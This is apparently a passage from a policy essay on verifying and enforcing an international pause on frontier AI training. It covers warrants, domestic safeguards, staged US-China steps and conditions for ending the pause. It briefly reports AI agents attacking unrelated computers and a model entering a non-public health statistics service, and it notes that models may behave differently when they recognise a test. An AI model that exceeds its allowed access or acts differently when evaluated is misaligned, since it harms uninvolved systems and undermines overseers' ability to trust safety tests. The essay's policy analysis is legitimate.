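The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, including searches under a treaty. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw few difficulties with inspecting the government's own missile sites but objected to enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention on private laboratories. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* raised a similar objection to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

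Congress tried to solve the problem in the 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect. Under 22 USC 6725, officials must first ask the owner for consent to an inspection. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials apply for an administrative warrant. They do not need evidence that the owner has done anything wrong, but they must show that the convention is in force, that it covers the site and that they chose the site by neutral criteria. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly.

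The rules for a challenge inspection are stricter. If the owner refuses, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe they will find evidence of a crime. According to the official text on GovInfo, the warrant must list the documents, data and computers that officials may inspect or seize, the earliest start and latest end of the visit, and the identities of the inspectors. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an inspection after a judge has approved it violates section 6726. The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* (1996) concluded that this combination of consent and warrants was constitutional.

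An AI treaty could use administrative warrants for most of its inspections. If each country accepted a yearly quota of inspections and inspectors chose registered sites at random, an American judge could approve the visits without any evidence against the owners, which is another advantage of quotas over inspections based on accusations.

A suspected undeclared site would be harder to inspect, because officials would need to show a judge probable cause and the MIRI draft gives the host country only 24 hours to open the site. A satellite photograph of cooling towers might not be enough, and the foreign government that made the accusation might refuse to reveal stronger evidence, such as an intercepted message or an agent's identity. Nobody knows how an American court would handle this, since no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

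Warrants also work better for single visits than for permanent monitoring. Governments would probably make monitoring a condition of the licence to run a large data centre, so the company would have agreed to it in advance, but its customers would not have. American courts have traditionally given people little protection for information they hand over to a business, although in 2018 the Supreme Court made an exception for mobile phone location records. A person's conversations with an AI model can reveal at least as much, so the law implementing a treaty should bar officials from looking up a named customer without a separate warrant.

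These rules would do little against an American government that was itself cheating. The accused government itself applies for the warrant, so it could present the accuser's evidence badly and then blame the judge for refusing. The 1998 law also lets the President refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security, so a President with a secret training site would not need to involve a court.

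### A state without independent courts

In China the police issue their own search warrants, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. In 2017 the country's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, told judges to reject judicial independence as a false Western ideal. A Chinese company therefore could not realistically use a court to keep inspectors out. The government could probably get foreign inspectors into a private data centre within hours, whereas an American owner could delay them for longer by going to court.

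This speed can harm people the police wrongly accuse. A Chinese researcher suspected of hiding chips would have no independent judge to appeal to. Foreign inspectors would have little reason to help, because their task is to find chips, and they might even welcome the authorities' thoroughness.

The difference could also cause disputes between the parties. Chinese officials might assume that Washington had arranged a judge's refusal, and American officials might say that a Chinese search proved nothing because the same government had chosen what to search for. A treaty could reduce the first problem by requiring the United States to answer the inspectors' question in another way if a court refused, for example by showing them the building's electricity and chip purchase records. The court's refusal would not pause the deadline for answering.

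To help citizens of authoritarian states, a treaty could set a maximum as well as a minimum for domestic enforcement. It could specify that compliance never requires a government to search homes that contain no chips above the limit, read private messages or stop researchers from travelling. This would not give Chinese researchers any real protection, because China already watches its population closely and could carry on doing so. But its government could no longer claim that the treaty required those measures, and other parties could refuse to supply equipment for them.

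### Which safeguards would hold

Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the enforcers through narrow legal powers, control by several countries and transparency. Carlsmith adds oversight by independent bodies and laws that expire. The proposals are sensible, but neither work examines how such safeguards perform against officials who want to get around them. The NSA's collection of Americans' phone records is a useful test because the programme had several of these safeguards on paper.

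Legal limits on surveillance can fail when officials interpret them broadly. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, let the government obtain records that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. Officials argued in secret that the records of nearly all American phone calls were relevant. An appeals court rejected that interpretation in 2015, after the NSA had relied on it for about nine years. A law that allows searches for "dangerous AI" would be open to similarly broad interpretation.

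A size floor is much harder to stretch because it is a number. If the law covers only groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents, an official who wants to search a flat with one gaming computer has to claim that a large cluster is inside, and anyone can see afterwards whether it was. A floor also prevents most abuse, since officials have no reason to build systems for watching people whom the treaty doesn't cover. But governments can lower the floor, and so can the head of the technical body under the MIRI draft's 30-day emergency power. National law could require the legislature to vote before domestic police gain any powers under the new number. This would delay enforcement after a sudden breakthrough, which is a drawback if the breakthrough is dangerous.

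Judges did not stop the phone programme either. A special court that met in secret and heard only the government's side approved it more than 30 times. Judicial approval is a stronger safeguard if a lawyer argues against each application and the court publishes its rulings once an investigation is over, but it still mainly restrains governments that obey their courts.

Published statistics can be accurate and still mislead. The Justice Department reported about 200 applications for business records in 2012, but readers could not tell that some of the resulting orders covered records of almost everybody's calls. Governments enforcing a pause should therefore publish how many people, sites and chips each order affected. A dishonest government could invent these numbers, but companies would know how many orders they had received and could contradict it, unless the law forbade them to speak.

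Outside auditors did better, though only after Snowden's leak. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the phone programme and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. A finding like this could end an unnecessary power. But a government can disable its auditors. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left too few to act. Auditors of a pause would be harder to disable if several institutions appointed them and the treaty body had to report any dismissal to all parties.

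Section 215 also had an expiry date, at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until it lapsed in 2020. The deadline helped once, in 2015, when the public had learned about the programme and Congress ended the bulk collection as a condition of renewal. Expiry dates seem to work when legislators know what they are renewing. For a pause, the most intrusive powers, such as questioning researchers, should expire separately from the limit on training, so that a legislature can drop those powers without leaving the treaty.

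Split control of keys is the only one of these safeguards that could physically stop a government. Chips would need approval from several bodies before starting a large training run or shutting down, so officials who controlled just one body could not secretly train a model or switch off a newspaper's computers. If five bodies held keys and four had to approve, a government that controlled three still could not act alone. But any two key holders could block legitimate work, and a government could arrest the holders on its own territory, so some keys would have to be held abroad. The arrangement would also depend on tamper-resistant chips that do not exist yet.

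Foreign inspectors and split keys mainly protect other states from cheating on the treaty, while courts, auditors, statistics and expiry dates mainly protect citizens from abuse. A government that controls its judges and its press can evade these four domestic safeguards. People in such countries would depend most on a high size floor, because it limits what the treaty requires their government to do.

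## Starting the agreement in stages and deciding when it ends

Governments could accept the limits, inspections and police powers gradually. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their full agreement does not exist yet, so they also propose a staged version that builds up to it from present conditions. In 2026 the United States and China took a few steps that could be a start, although both countries' leaders have rejected calls to slow down.

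### Where governments stand

In 2026, much of the pressure for a slowdown came from inside the AI industry. In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause that companies and countries could verify, and in July, employees of AI companies asked in an open letter for tools to pace development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

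Amodei wants AI progress to slow but does not want a treaty to pause it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that China could not overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reported in September that Trump and Xi had both rebuffed the industry's calls even to slow down.

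At their Washington summit that month, the two leaders agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the preparatory talks left out chip export controls. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that a week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert.

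Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed global AI regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. China's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, but VOA did not find this in any written statement. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action* relays a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders want regulations. That is hard to reconcile with his speech unless he meant national regulations.

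Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restriction. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the two countries' competition over AI.

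Larger groups of countries have gone no further. In September, all G20 members, including China and Russia, backed the American "Carolina Principles", which advise governments to avoid creating new regulators, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). The principles now go for adoption to the G20 leaders, who had not yet met as of 4 December 2026. They meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20*.

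The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit training, count chips or admit inspectors. Bessent also expects the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release, but China's public summary of the agenda did not list them.

### From warnings to limits

The staged route in the MIRI draft starts with transparency measures and ends with the full limits. The table sorts the draft's main measures, and steps that governments and companies have already begun, into four stages by how much each would expose. The third stage's ceiling of 10^26 operations is an invented halfway point.

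| Stage | What governments would do | What present tools can verify | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Run an incident channel and put evaluators in AI companies | Companies' practices, but not whether a government is hiding an incident | Little, since each side reveals only what it chooses |
| Counting | Declare large data centres and test inspection equipment together | Most sites of 10,000 or more H100s, from satellites, electricity use and sales records | Some, since each side reveals its computing capacity |
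| High ceiling | Stop training runs above 10^26 operations and accept a yearly quota of visits | Large runs at declared sites, if inspectors can read code and check network links | A good deal, since foreigners enter commercial sites |
| Full limits | Apply the 10^24 ceiling, register clusters of more than 16 H100s and restrict research | Large sites fairly well, 1,000-chip sites poorly and research worst of all | The most, since inspections reach military sites and governments may punish violators |

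Only the last two stages would slow AI development. A high ceiling on training compute could start without new hardware. A secret run of 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 H100s for about 290 days, and observers can usually find a site of that size unless somebody is actively hiding it. The ceiling would stop the largest companies from training bigger models without affecting universities or most businesses. The full limits would have to wait for better ways of finding small clusters, because until then the parties could not check compliance.

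The parties also have to decide what triggers each new stage. A fixed date puts pressure on reluctant officials, but it could bring a limit into force before anyone can verify it. The parties could avoid that problem by setting a condition instead, such as inspectors finding fewer than one false entry in 1,000 when they sample the chip register, but a government could then stall by failing the test. Negotiators could combine the two by setting a date for each stage and allowing one short postponement if verification is not ready.

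### Choosing a first step

Embedded evaluators would give the most detailed view of a company's work. Amodei wants them to have access like an employee's, so they can check training methods as well as finished models and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the voluntary accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September recommends similar steps. But Beijing would have little reason to trust an American evaluator's report on an American company, and a company that volunteered could later withdraw. Evaluators would be more useful to a treaty if the law required them and each side could eventually choose some of the evaluators in the other's companies.

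Incident warnings expose much less, and the channel for them already exists on paper. The difficulty is deciding what to report. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, and an OpenAI model entered a non-public part of an Australian health statistics service. It is unclear whether either event would have required a call to Beijing. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The channel also offers no way to tell whether a year without warnings means that nothing went wrong or that incidents went unreported.

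Declaring chips would help a later treaty more, because inspectors need a starting figure to compare with factory records. It would also be awkward for China, because an honest declaration would have to include smuggled Nvidia chips. Washington would probably have to promise not to punish anyone over declared chips, which would look like forgiving violations of its own export controls. The two governments left those controls out of their preparatory talks in September, but negotiations over declaring chips would make the subject hard to avoid.

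Joint trials of inspection equipment would expose the fewest secrets. Engineers from both countries could meet at a test site with ordinary chips and a harmless model, and try to fool each other's power meters and network taps. These trials would resemble the limited technical exchanges that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with, although he warned that distrust could hinder even those. The trials would not reveal what either country was doing elsewhere, and each side would learn some ways of defeating the devices. It is still much better to discover those weaknesses before a treaty depends on the devices.

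Joint trials of verification equipment and a basic chip count should start before evaluators and incident warnings. Trials take years to produce equipment that both sides accept, and chip sales records become harder to follow as chips change hands. Evaluators and incident warnings are useful, but two governments could have both for a decade without getting closer to a limit they can verify.

### Moving too late or disclosing too early

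Each year of preparation makes a pause harder to oversee. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes feedback loops in AI research and the spread of hardware more likely. If the number of AI chips doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, a census that missed 1% of them would miss about 200,000 chips today and 800,000 a year from now.

AI systems may also be speeding up the research that makes limits obsolete. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These results suggest that negotiators should not assume research will move at the pace of a few years ago. They do not show that AI research as a whole is 52 times faster, because the test has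 a fixed goal and Anthropic ran it on its own models.

Moving quickly is also risky, because a government that discloses first may get nothing in return. In the earlier trust example, a joint pause was worth 4 to each state and an open race 2, so a successful deal leaves each state better off by 2. Suppose that declaring every data centre leaves a state worse off by 1 if the talks then collapse, because its rival has learned the location and amount of its computing power. Declaring is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one third.

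The chance of success needed to justify starting is much lower if both sides disclose in small, matched steps. With ten equal steps, a state whose rival walks away after the first loses only 0.1, so starting is worthwhile even with a 5% chance of success. A rival could leave after the ninth step, but by then it would have disclosed nearly everything too.

Digital fingerprints, like those inspectors could use for computing records, would make these steps safer. Each government would write an entry for every site, add a random number to each entry so that nobody could guess its contents from the fingerprint, and hand over all the fingerprints on the first day. At each step, both sides would reveal the same share of their entries, chosen at random. Neither could change an entry after seeing what the other had disclosed, although a government could still leave out a site or invent an entry at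 the start. Including blank entries would hide the number of sites.

Declaring equal shares of their chips would not be equally sensitive for the two countries, however. China has far fewer chips, so its declaration might reveal a weakness, while an American one would reveal the size of the US lead. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a workable pact could use shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without requiring trust. Matched disclosure follows the same logic because each side risks little before seeing the other act, but the current dialogue has no enforceable brakes.

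### Deciding that a pause can end

A fixed term is the easiest ending to negotiate because each government knows how long it is giving up training. Amodei's November proposal for US law uses one on a small scale. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. But a fixed term may end before anyone has solved the problem that justified the pause.

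A renewal vote lets governments take account of what they have learned, but the result may depend on what happens if they disagree. If the United States and China both have a veto and the pause ends unless they renew it, either can end it alone. If it instead continues until both agree to stop, either can prolong it, and a government that was ahead when the pause began might do so to keep its lead.

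Ending the pause when safety conditions are met fits its purpose best. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. They also say that nobody, including regulators, currently knows how to align advanced AI with human values, so nobody can write a reliable test of alignment. In November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a more gradual version in which companies would have to demonstrate suitable safeguards before their models passed each new level of capability. Companies would first have to show that people can see and understand what a model is doing.

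OpenAI suggests measuring these levels by how well a model predicts text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate this measure differently, which makes their results hard to compare. A treaty would need one method and one set of test texts, which the parties would have to keep secret from developers. Even then, the results would show how capable a model is but not whether it is safe.

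Safety tests can also prove less than they seem to. As with samples of the chip register, 300 clean results would show only that a model probably fails fewer than about 1% of similar tests. Showing that it fails fewer than one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Both figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test. Certifiers would therefore need other evidence, such as whether auditors can find dangerous behaviour that another team has deliberately trained into a model.

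Developers want to train again, inspectors may want to keep their jobs, and governments will compare their position with their rivals', so none of them should certify safety alone. It would be better to use a panel of scientists from several countries who have no recent ties to the companies or the treaty body. The panel would publish its evidence and any dissent, and governments would then vote on whether to accept the remaining risk, since this is a political decision. Requiring the panel's approval before governments raise any limit would stop two impatient governments from ignoring the danger, but it would also give the panel a veto, so its members should serve limited terms.

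### The rush when limits lift

If a pause limits neither chip production nor research, AI progress could jump when it ends. If the number of chips doubled every six months and algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a company with the same share of the world's chips would have 64 times as much hardware and methods 27 times as efficient. Its training runs could then use the equivalent of about 1,700 times as much computing power as before. If factories only replaced worn-out chips and efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, the increase over the same period would be 3.4-fold.

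As a small example, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, though far from all.

A known end date weakens deterrence as it approaches. The main deterrent to cheating is the threat that a rival will start training again, but a month before the limits lift, carrying out that threat would end the pause only a month early. Companies would also have good reason to buy chips, prepare data and save their best ideas for the day the limits lift.

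The parties could raise the computing limit gradually instead of setting a single end date. If they started from 10^24 operations and tripled the limit every six months, the fifth increase would take it past 10^26, two years after the first increase. They should test the models trained at each level before allowing the next, because better algorithms would make each step larger than the increase in computation alone. They could also apply Amodei's waiting period, so that a new model was not immediately used to help build its successor.

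Limits on chip production during the pause would reduce the chip stockpile, and inspections would have to continue until the last limit was gone. New methods are harder to deal with than chips. Requiring companies to publish them before the ceiling rose would remove a secret advantage, but it would also help anyone with hidden chips. It would be safer to require developers to register the methods privately with the treaty body before using them in a large run, so that inspectors could first test their combined effect on a small model.

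### How long is too long?

An indefinite pause under a treaty could entrench the officials who oversee it, because they would lose their powers if they decided the danger had passed. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes a related objection to Amodei's milder plan from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil. He complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that established companies would write rules to keep out competitors.

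Safety conditions can make this worse if they are impossible to meet. If the panel wants evidence about models more capable than today's, but the treaty prohibits anyone from training them, no one can produce that evidence. The parties would need to allow a few closely monitored experiments above the ceiling, which the MIRI draft's exceptions might permit, and accept some of the risk the pause is meant to prevent.

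Supporters of a long pause reply that if making superintelligence safe takes 20 years of research, a two-year pause may only delay the danger by two years, and the world may have more chips when the pause ends. Amodei, by contrast, thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, although he thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful operation and moderate caution are enough, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

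Nobody has good evidence about how long the research will take, so a treaty should not depend on either forecast. One compromise would be a three-year term. If the parties could not agree to renew it, the ceiling would rise by one step and inspections would continue. Overseers would have to persuade both governments again to keep the full limits, but one government's refusal would not end every restriction at once. It would require an exception to the panel's veto. It would also allow some additional training before anyone had shown it to be safe, which supporters of a strict halt would probably reject.
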